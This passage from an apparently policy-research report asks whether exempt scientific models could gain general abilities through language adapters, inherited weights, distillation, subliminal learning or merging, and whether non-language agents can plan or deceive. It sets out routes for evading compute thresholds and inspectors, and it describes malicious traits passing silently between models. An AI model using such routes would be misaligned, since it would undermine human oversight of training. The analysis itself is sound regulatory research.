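loss = −Σ log p(answer tokenⱼ | h₁ … hₙ, question, earlier answer tokens)

If the language model uses 5,120 numbers per token, *W* has 5,120 × 6,144 weights, or about 31 million. That is 0.03% of the weights in the largest ESM3. Developers often add a second stage that also adjusts the language model, but they usually leave the scientific model unchanged. The owner of an exempt protein model could therefore attach a chatbot to it and truthfully say that the protein model was never trained on English text.

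### LLaVA

The best-known example is LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents it as the minimal template for such systems.

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze both models and trained only *W*, on 595,000 pictures with captions. This took less than four hours on eight A100 chips. In the second stage they trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, which took less than ten hours. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures.

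The language model can stay frozen throughout training. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that training only the linear layer was enough for LLaVA to chat about pictures, though it took longer.

LLaVA benefited from CLIP's training on captioned pictures, because CLIP's vectors already reflected how people describe things. But the method also works without that advantage. Assran and colleagues connected a language model to V-JEPA 2, which had learned from video without captions, and the pair was among the best of its size at answering questions about videos.

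### The arithmetic

The one-day figure comes from LLaVA-1.5, an improved version described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It used larger images and a two-layer adapter, and was trained on 1.2 million public examples. The two training stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100s.

An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which matches the weekly figure from Heim and Koessler. Real training runs well below that speed. Assuming 40% of it:

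8 chips × 26 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

For the original LLaVA, the same calculation gives at most 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40% is a guess, but it doesn't matter much here because even at full speed, training LLaVA-1.5 would have taken only 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fortieth of the monitoring threshold.

Freezing the language model removes only two of the usual six operations per weight per token, the ones that compute how each weight should change. The error still has to pass back through the model to reach the adapter, so about four remain. The run takes little compute mainly because it needs so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that they could randomly discard up to 75% of the data without significantly reducing LLaVA-1.5's performance.

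Larger models would take more compute, though probably not enough to reach the threshold. The same training with a language model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running 600,000 proteins of 300 amino acids through the largest ESM3 would add about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The developer would have to do that only once, because a frozen model always gives the same vectors for the same protein. The total would be about a twentieth of the threshold.

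Inspectors probably wouldn't notice the machine either. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and the machine's eight A100s are equal to only two or three H100s.

These figures exclude the cost of the two models, which is far larger. But the developer of an exempt scientific model has already paid for it, and the language model can be one with public weights.

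### BioReason and Evolla

*BIOREASON* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) presents BioReason, a system that reads DNA and writes explanations in English. The developers froze a one-billion-parameter version of the DNA model Evo 2 and connected it through a linear layer to Qwen3, a language model with up to 4 billion parameters. They adjusted Qwen3 by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

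In the main task, the model receives a normal stretch of DNA, a mutated version, and text about the gene and the chain of molecular interactions it belongs to, and must name the resulting disease. This task had only 1,449 examples, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations used in training. In another task, the model receives less text and must say whether a mutation is harmful.

| Task | DNA and language models together | Language model alone | DNA model alone |
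|---|---|---|---|
| Name the disease | 97.2% | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| Tell harmful from harmless mutations in genes | 80.2% | 49.0% | 70.1% |

(The language model on its own received the DNA as ordinary letters.)

On the disease task, the language model alone did nearly as well as it did when paired with the DNA model. On the harmful-or-harmless task, the language model alone did no better than chance, so the pair must have relied heavily on the DNA model.

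Training on the disease task should have taken Fallahpour and colleagues very little computation because the dataset was so small. Each example has at most about 4,100 DNA tokens and perhaps a thousand tokens of text, so by the usual formula one pass through the training set takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the monitoring threshold, although reinforcement learning and training on the much larger set of harmful and harmless mutations would add to the total.

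Evolla, a system that answers questions about proteins, must have cost far more. It has 80 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Evolla* reports that the system was trained on 546 million questions and answers, containing 150 billion word tokens. According to CBIRT, a bioinformatics news site, Evolla has the same three-part design: a protein model, a module that compresses and aligns that model's output, and a language model that writes the answer.

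If the developers used all of that text once, training would have taken between 5 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, depending on how much of the system was frozen. They would have needed approval under the draft agreement, but would have stayed well below its 10²⁴ limit.

It is hard to tell how much this extra training improved Evolla. *Decoding the Molecular Language of Proteins with Evolla* (2025), the preprint that presents it, says the system was also refined on preferred and rejected answers. *Prot2Chat*, which compares a rival system with a 10-billion-parameter Evolla, notes that Evolla also looks up outside knowledge when it answers. A correct answer could therefore come from the protein model, the language model or a retrieved document. AI also generated the questions and answers Evolla was trained on, so some of its apparent expertise may come from another model.

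### When the language model doesn't use the science

BioReason's answers come with step-by-step explanations, which may not show how it reached them. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes BioReason as deriving its predictions directly from raw DNA by reasoning through molecular mechanisms, but a later experiment casts doubt on this description.

Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested whether several of these systems depend on their scientific component. They scrambled the DNA, protein or cell data and left the accompanying text unchanged. They also made the data and text conflict, for example by pairing the DNA from one case with the gene description from another, so that the two pointed to different diseases.

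| System | Scientific input | Score with real input | Score with scrambled input | Input it followed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA | 84.7% | 84.7% | Text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro | Proteins | 0.855 | 0.856 | Text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT | DNA | 98.8% | 50.2% | Not tested |
| CellWhisperer | Gene activity in a cell | 0.98 | 0.53 | Gene activity, 96.1% |

(The scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared between rows. ChatNT's is for finding one kind of boundary within genes, and CellWhisperer's is for one collection of immune cells.)

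BioReason named the right disease just as often when its DNA input was scrambled, although 7% of its answers changed. BioReason-Pro, a 2026 successor that reads proteins through ESM3, gave similar results. The original developers hadn't released their versions of BioReason, so Fang and colleagues used versions from another 2026 paper, also co-written by Fesser. The original may therefore have used its DNA input somewhat more than the versions tested.

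This is probably because the text made the DNA unnecessary. In all but 165 of the 1,449 disease questions, the same text always went with the same disease. A language model can learn that link without reading any DNA, and training then does little to make it learn anything harder. ChatNT's questions contain no such clues, so it has to use the DNA. The only text Prot2Text-V2 receives is a protein's name and species. When the name conflicted with the protein, the model's output followed the protein 97% of the time.

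BioReason's adapter passed the relevant information to the language model, which made little use of it. Fang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict the disease from Evo 2's output. On the 165 questions that the text didn't settle, the probe got 73.6% right. After the adapter had converted the same vectors, a probe got 73.5% right. A predictor that used only the text got 70.8%.

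The explanations were also unreliable. On 145 test questions, one version of BioReason always described the mutation as a change from T to C, even when the researchers scrambled the DNA. Its description was correct in only 7.2% of the cases where one letter had replaced another. Further training with reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7% but didn't make it depend more on the DNA.

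Fang and colleagues then trained BioReason specifically to name the changed letters. It answered 67% of the test questions correctly, but most of these involved genomes that were also in its training data. On new genomes, it got about 15% right, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common change.

Vision systems can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA was shown a picture of a rocking chair and answered that it was partly made of silk. GPT-4, without the picture, correctly answered that it was wood, because rocking chairs usually are. A pair can therefore score well on a test of its scientific model when the language model can predict the likely answer without it.

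### Revealed or borrowed?

If an adapter revealed a general ability that a protein model already had, the model would have been dangerous before anyone attached the adapter, and exempting it would have been a mistake. If the ability came from the language model, the exempt protein model might still be harmless on its own.

The experiments suggest that the combined system gets its scientific knowledge from the scientific model and its general ability from the language model. The probes confirmed that Evo 2 already contained information about which mutations cause which diseases, and the language model could put that information into words. The adapter didn't draw any knowledge of English, people or computers out of Evo 2, because Evo 2's developers had given it no data from which to learn those things.

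LLaVA shows how the two kinds of ability can combine. Given a scene from the film *Titanic* that showed a couple on a boat, it described how the film ends, which it couldn't have worked out from the picture alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's knowledge of text. LLaVA also named Elon Musk in a photograph and in a joke picture of him dressed as a dog, although he never appeared in the data used to connect CLIP to Vicuna. CLIP had probably learned to recognise his face, and Vicuna supplied the other information about him.

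Replacing one model in a pair also helps to show where the pair's ability comes from. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one and kept the same image model, the system's score on a test of open-ended visual conversation rose from 31.1 to 36.1. None of the other changes they tried, including more data and higher-resolution images, raised that score as much.

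Fang and colleagues tested only biological tasks, so none of this rules out some general skill inside a scientific model. A researcher could look for one by attaching a protein model to a small, weak language model and testing whether the pair got better at puzzles unrelated to biology. They would need to repeat the test using a protein model with random weights, because training an adapter also teaches the pair something.

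### Reprogramming a fixed network

Model reprogramming comes closer to testing for hidden breadth, because it doesn't involve a language model. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein at Google took networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and made them do other tasks without changing their weights.

One task was to count white squares in a small picture. The researchers placed the picture in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with coloured noise:

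input = small picture + P, where P is the border

They then assigned new meanings to the network's existing labels, so that "tench" meant one square, "goldfish" meant two, and so on. Training adjusted only the numbers in *P*, which was the same for every picture, to make the network give the right label. With the trained border, the networks counted the squares almost perfectly, and with a different border they recognised well over 90% of handwritten digits.

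Reprogramming worked much worse on networks with random weights, so it must have relied partly on what the trained networks had learned. They had probably learned to detect edges and shapes, which helps with many visual tasks. Reprogramming can also work on a different kind of data from the one the network was trained on. In 2021 researchers turned a speech-recognition network into a classifier for other signals that vary over time, and it matched or beat the best methods on most of 30 datasets.

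These results are a good reason not to judge a model by the task its developer gives it. An exempt network can have uses that neither its output labels nor its training data would suggest. But counting squares is much simpler than planning or deception, and each new task needed its own training. Evo 2 is more flexible, since it can infer a rule from examples in a prompt without further training, but Breslow and colleagues tested this only on short strings of digits.

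Researchers can also credit a fixed network with results that come from other parts of the system. Several recent methods adapt frozen or nearly frozen language models to forecast things like electricity use. In 2024 researchers removed the language model from three of these methods, or replaced it with a much simpler component, and the forecasts were usually as good or better. Random networks also did surprisingly well in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. An inspector who succeeded in reprogramming an exempt model would therefore still have to check whether a random network did just as well.

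### What an interface adds to the danger

A language model paired with a scientific model probably poses about the same risk of loss of control as the language model alone. The language model supplies the planning, the knowledge of people and the ability to use a computer, and an adapter that lets it read proteins doesn't make it much better at any of these.

A scientific model with a language interface could pose a greater biological weapons risk than either part alone. An interface that worked well would let beginners use a genome model's predictions, removing much of the protection that comes from the model's lack of language. Today's interfaces might mislead beginners as often as they help them, since BioReason can describe the same mutation in every case and beginners are the least likely to notice.

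LLaVA and BioReason pass information only from the scientific model to the language model, so they can describe a picture or a stretch of DNA but can't design one. To design a virus, the language model would have to send requests to the scientific model.

A language model that can write code can use a protein model without an adapter. It can run the protein model as an ordinary program, read the resulting sequences and try again with different settings. Liu and colleagues mention several systems from 2023 in which a language model coordinates image models in roughly this way. Connecting two models like this takes no training computation, so a limit on training can't prevent it, however low.

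Adapters are a greater concern if an exempt model has learned something general that it can't express in its own outputs. That seems unlikely for protein models but more plausible for video models. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict what people do next, and it could answer questions about videos once a language model was attached. If a developer used an exemption to train a video model with a hundred times as much computation as V-JEPA 2, anyone with the weights could add a language interface for a tiny fraction of the model's original cost.

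## Can a model trained on exempt data inherit abilities from a language model?

An adapter leaves the scientific model unchanged, so an inspector can still see two separate models. A developer can also transfer a language model's abilities into the scientific model's own weights, where they are much harder to find.

Every training run starts from a set of weights, which can be random numbers or the finished weights of an earlier model. Suppose a developer takes gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, and trains it only on protein sequences. An inspector who checks that run will find no English in the data. The model should still fail the data-domain criterion because of its earlier training, but the inspector won't know this without asking where the starting weights came from.

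The developer could also train on data that a language model wrote, or combine the weights of models trained separately. A model's lineage is the record of every earlier model whose weights or outputs went into it. Examining the data from a single training run doesn't reveal this lineage.

### Starting from a language model's weights

A model initialized from a language model's weights starts with all of that model's knowledge and abilities. Training it on proteins then rewards only better predictions of proteins, so its ability to use English should fade, but small experiments suggest that a short training run weakens it only a little.

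Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,000 replies made up entirely of numbers. The copies they used as controls still gave a proper answer about 99% of the time when asked to name a favourite animal, the same as before. (The replies followed instructions in English, but the training didn't score the model on those.)

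In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that Pythia-160M, a very small text model, got worse at predicting text the longer they trained it on numbers. Their training barely affected OLMo-1B, which is about six times as large.

A model may retain knowledge it seems to have forgotten. In 2025 researchers taught a language model facts about one set of invented people and then about another. Its accuracy on the first set collapsed within a couple of hundred steps of training on the second. But when they retrained it on half of the first set, it also recovered most of its accuracy on the other half.

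Supplying knowledge that a model never had takes much more training. Also in 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed documents about dangerous biology from the text they used to train models. These models resisted up to 300 million tokens of training meant to teach them the subject, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

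An exempt run would be far longer than any of these. Training on trillions of protein tokens might erase most of a language model's English, but nobody seems to have tested this, and the developer could stop training before that happened.

The new model can also differ in size from the old one. Developers can build a larger model around a smaller one's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that this saves 20–76% of the computation.

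### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can pass on a great deal of the teacher's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write most of about 800,000 training examples, and trained smaller models on them. One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American maths contest for school pupils. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

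R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student trained on each one twice, its extra training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to be monitored under the draft agreement.

Those examples were mostly written in ordinary language. An exempt student would see only permitted data, such as protein sequences generated by a language model. It could learn about proteins from the teacher's sequences, but not English, unless the developer had encoded English text in them. A language model might also design sequences that teach general rule-finding faster than natural data does. In both cases the abilities would have to come from patterns in the data, but some experiments suggest that a student can also pick up traits with no visible connection to the data.

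### A fondness for owls

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, a group led from Anthropic, reported that a language model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. The basic experiment went like this:

1. They told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
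3. They discarded every reply that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. According to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, this removed 23–38% of the data.
4. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, named it 12% of the time. So the student's preference for owls came from training on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls, rather than from training on numbers in general.

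Another control tested whether certain numbers stood for owls. Shuffling the numbers across all the replies kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, and most of the effect disappeared.

Besides teachers with harmless preferences for animals, the group used one that had learned to give malicious answers. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, the student recommended crime and violence. The headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, comes from one such answer.

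The effect mostly did not occur when the teacher and student were different models. The main exception was a pair of OpenAI models that apparently had the same starting weights.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes a small enough step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data, the student can't get worse by the measure used to train the teacher.

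The idea behind the proof is short. Let *d* be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. For some input, let *J* be the grid of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about *J* × *d*. If the loss is the squared difference, one step of imitation moves the student's weights in this direction:

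step = Jᵀ × (J × d)

To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two together:

step · d = ‖J × d‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move along it at all. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to *d*.

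The theorem covers only one tiny training step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student acquires. The group measured this in a small experiment. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same random starting weights learned to imitate only the extra outputs, on pictures of pure noise. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, although it had never seen one in training. A student with different starting weights didn't learn to recognise digits.

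That experiment is the most relevant to an exemption because it transferred an ability, not just a preference. It also means that a rule requiring a random start isn't quite enough, because a developer could train a language model and a supposedly exempt model from the same random numbers, then use the first to teach the second. Nobody has shown that this works for large models, and an inspector could easily prevent it by choosing the random numbers.

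### Replications and disagreements

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral, a French model. The largest effects were for politicians. A control copy of Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a copy trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump. The effect also appeared, but was weaker, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. For a few animals the effect reversed, and students of a teacher that favored dogs mentioned dogs less.

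Their results suggest that the trait is hard to find by inspecting the data. A simple classifier they trained to tell a panda-loving model's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. Filtering ordinary prose may not work either. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports that traits passed through paraphrased text despite heavy filtering, though only two of the five traits passed strongly.

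Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters, using many small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as a clear success if the student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
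| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

(A gain of one point means that the student was one percentage point more likely to name the animal.)

So a preference can pass between unrelated models, but usually very weakly.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to its internal calculations, and that the student learns to add nearly the same list. Different models represent the same trait with different lists, so a model learns the trait poorly from another model's outputs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*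 (2026) argues that the teacher turns its preference into numbers almost as arbitrarily as a random network would. If so, only a student with very similar internal structure can recover the preference from those numbers.

Researchers dispute whether the effect would occur in a large training run. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions before each question. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instructions it had seen in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues got the effect when training all of a model's weights, but showed this only for Pythia-160M.

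They also found that preferences cross between models more strongly when the student writes some text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. With this method, a liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the transfer probably came from the teacher giving higher probabilities to words such as "bear", because it fell sharply in a related test that left animal names out of the comparison. A protein model has no such words in its vocabulary, but a drafter should still count a teacher's probabilities as training data, since they contain more information than the outputs alone.

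Subliminal learning is therefore a small problem for an exemption if the rule already covers starting weights. Except in the digit experiment, the students had already been trained on language, and they acquired a new preference among animals they could already represent. A protein model that started from random weights has no representation of owls, so it can't acquire a preference for them.

### Combining the weights of two models

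Developers can also combine models without any further training. If models A and B both came from the same starting model, they can add both sets of changes to it:

merged weights = start + a × (A − start) + b × (B − start)

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much of each model goes into the mixture. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the Japanese company Sakana AI described merging a model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at mathematics, using a program that tried many mixtures and kept the best. The merged model solved 52% of a set of school maths problems in Japanese, while the best of the three original models solved 30%.

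A merged model inherits some skills from each parent, but the changes that training made to the parents' weights can interfere with each other, so it may be worse than a parent at that parent's speciality. Later training erodes the inherited skills as it would in any other model. A limit on training computation doesn't restrict merging, because merging involves no training.

All three of Sakana's models descended from the same language model, Mistral 7B. Averaging usually fails for models trained from separate random weights, because weights in the same position don't correspond. A developer therefore couldn't simply average a language model with a protein model like ESM3 if the protein model had started from random weights. If it had started from the language model, merging the two could restore some of the English it lost while training on proteins.

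### What a strict rule would cost

Most people who start a scientific model from a language model do it because it's cheaper than starting from nothing, not to evade anything. In 2024, Chinese researchers made ProLLaMA by training Meta's Llama 2 on protein sequences. In 2025, Google and Yale University built a model of cells on Google's Gemma. They wrote each cell's gene activity as a list of gene names so that a text model could process it. One of the model's predictions, about a drug that might make tumours more visible to the immune system, held up in a laboratory test.

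The weights of a model trained to evade the moratorium could look exactly like those of an honest scientist's model, so a rule can't depend on motive and has to either bar both models or allow both.

A ban on language-model weights would hurt some fields much more than others. Judging by RT-2, robotics would lose the most, while forecasting and protein classification would probably lose little. ESM3 and Evo 2, the biology models large enough to need an exemption, both started from random weights, so the ban wouldn't affect them. Most of the projects the ban would affect are small enough to go ahead without an exemption.

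A ban on all data generated by other models would do more damage. It would exclude ESM3, for example, whose developers trained it partly on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold and a similar program, because laboratories have measured far fewer. Those programs don't write English, so the rule could allow data from models that would themselves qualify for the exemption and exclude data from language models.

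### Counting the ancestors' computation

Aguirre would add a teacher's computation to its student's total, so even a small model distilled from R1 would start out over the draft agreement's limit. He also wants to cap the computation used to run models, which would restrict how much data a large teacher could produce.

Adding a teacher model's computation to its student's total works well for an ordinary limit on computation, but it does little for an exemption, which lifts that limit. An exempt protein model would stay exempt even if R1's computation were added to its total. The rule would also have to pass on the teacher's status, so that a model with a non-exempt ancestor isn't exempt either.

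Counting a teacher model's training computation in full can also be excessive. Claude wrote some of BioReason's training data, so a literal reading would add all of Claude's training computation to BioReason's total. Much of the text now on the internet came from chatbots, so almost any new text model is trained partly on the output of models that its developer can't identify.

Scher and colleagues limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which would let a developer train an old language model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion protein tokens, roughly an eighth of the number used to train the largest ESM3. This limit restricts the use of old language models without requiring anyone to assess their abilities, and an exemption that lifted it would remove that protection. The limit doesn't cover a new model trained on an old model's outputs, although inspectors could perhaps refuse such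 a run under the draft's list of approved methods.

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for loopholes in the American and European computation thresholds. They recommend counting fine-tuning towards the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, because they found a measurable improvement (around 2%) in a language model's general performance at about that point. For models that reuse an earlier one, through distillation or similar methods, they recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold reduction in the computation needed. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP might then count as if it had taken 2 × 10²⁴.

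Their 15% rule assumes that the later training resembles the original, so it would be a bad fit for a model that changes domain. For the largest ESM3, 15% is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on some 270 billion tokens of English that wouldn't count. A protein model could learn a good deal of English from that.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that came closer to regulating models by lineage. It covered copies of a regulated model, even after light fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It would therefore have covered a scientific model built on a regulated language model's weights. The bill would not have covered a student model trained only on the language model's outputs, because such a model isn't a copy.

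### Testing for a common ancestor

All of these rules depend on developers telling the truth about where a model came from. An inspector can check their claims about starting weights. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University published statistical tests of whether two models began from separate random weights.

The tests use the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. If someone shuffles them and rewires the connections to match, the network gives the same outputs as before. Two models with separate random starts should therefore resemble each other no more in their actual order than in a shuffled one. If one descended from the other, the unit in a given position still tends to resemble the unit in the same position in its ancestor. The inspector measures the similarity, repeats the measurement on many shuffled copies, and calculates:

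p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

With 99 shuffled copies, a result of 0.01 means that none of them matched as well as the real order did. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair, including some where a developer had heavily fine-tuned one of the models. A dishonest developer could hide a model's origin by shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that still works in this case because it matches up the units first, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

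These tests require the weights of both models, so they can't reveal descent from a language model that a company has kept secret. They also can't detect distillation, because a student model trained from random weights is unrelated to its teacher by this measure. An inspector could more simply attend the start of the run and supply the starting weights, either by generating them randomly or by taking them from a model that is already exempt, which removes the need to search for an ancestor afterwards.

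For data, the developer would have to keep a record of which models produced it, and a single step back isn't enough. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen, each a fresh copy trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth still did in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that the models had seen in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal calculations still showed a trace of the preference. Testing the finished model's behaviour could therefore miss what a complete record would reveal. (The experiment covered one harmless trait, and every generation restarted from the same model.)

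Even a complete record can miss some influence. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, describes changing models' favourite animals without a teacher model. Long and Paulo took numbers from an ordinary random number generator, calculated which ones would push the model towards elephants, and left some of the others out of the training score. A record of that data would correctly show that no model wrote it, so an inspector would also have to ask how the developer chose what to train on. However, this method, like the owl experiments, needs a model that has already learned about the animal.

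## Can a system without natural language plan, recognise its situation or deceive?

A model that inherits nothing from a language model could still learn to plan and to mislead people. Some game-playing agents already do both within their games, because their developers trained them with rewards. The evidence for situational awareness without language is much weaker.

### Definitions that don't depend on asking

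Researchers can ask a chatbot what it is and what it intends, although its answers may be unreliable. They can't ask a program that only moves pieces on a board, so they need to define each of these abilities in terms of behaviour.

A system has agency to the extent that it chooses actions because they advance a goal. Researchers can test this by changing the system's surroundings so that its usual actions no longer achieve the goal, then checking whether it finds others that do.

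Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is training, testing or using it. A researcher can set the same task in a test and in ordinary use, and look for a difference in behaviour. If the behaviour differs, the researcher can then change the signs that revealed the test and see whether the difference remains.

Strategic deception means causing another party to hold a false belief because that belief serves a goal. To test for it, a researcher checks whether the system misleads others mainly when they can see what it does and when it gains from their mistake. A stricter test puts the system in a situation unlike any in its training, where the ways of misleading others that it learned there don't work.

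### How rewards produce goals

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and observes what has changed. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that most early deep-learning models passively learned to match inputs to outputs, while a reinforcement learner finds out by trial and error what its actions lead to.

Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

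return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1

As in Dreamer 4's Minecraft practice, training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. In the simplest methods, the change is proportional to the difference:

change in log p(action) ∝ return − expected return

The program can learn which of its moves were good without anyone telling it. If giving up a piece early tends to lead to a win 50 moves later, the program becomes more likely to make that move, so it can learn to accept a loss now for a gain much later.

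In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used nearly this method to train a transformer to play an online strategy game with hidden information. The transformer played against itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. If those chips were H100s, running them at full capacity for a week would use about a quarter of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft agreement begins monitoring.

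Winning a game doesn't prove that a program plans, because it could have learned good reactions to a huge number of positions without predicting what would happen next.

### Plans inside a puzzle player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

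The network had no built-in simulator and learned only from reward. Bush and colleagues said it would count as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They first trained linear probes on the 32 numbers that each layer of the network stores for each square. The probes predicted whether the player would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board alone, so the network was representing its future moves. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

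The network also changed its routes as it computed. In some examples it extended one route forward from a box and another backward from a target, then dropped a route that was blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

To check that these plans caused the moves, they changed them. Each probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*, that stands for a prediction such as "the player will never step here". The researchers added it to the network's own numbers, *g*, for the squares along a short path:

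g′ = g + w

The researchers also added the list for the first step of a longer path. When they made this change to the last layer, the player took the longer path in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they added random lists of similar size. A similar change sent a box along a longer path in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random lists.

This is good evidence of planning without language, but in a very small world. The network's layout matches the Sokoban grid square by square, which probably made plans easier for the network to form and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

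### New tasks within minutes

A system that can only play Sokoban poses little of the danger a moratorium is meant to prevent. AdA, an agent from DeepMind, is much more flexible. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

Each task has its own rules about objects. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. Some of these rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It sees the world through a simulated camera and receives its goal in an artificial notation. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and remembers earlier attempts even though its weights don't change.

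On 1,000 tasks that it hadn't trained on, AdA improved with more attempts in over 80% of cases. In one of the tasks that the researchers designed by hand, it tried different pairs of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 such tasks its score rose about as fast as that of human players, or slightly faster. (The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.)

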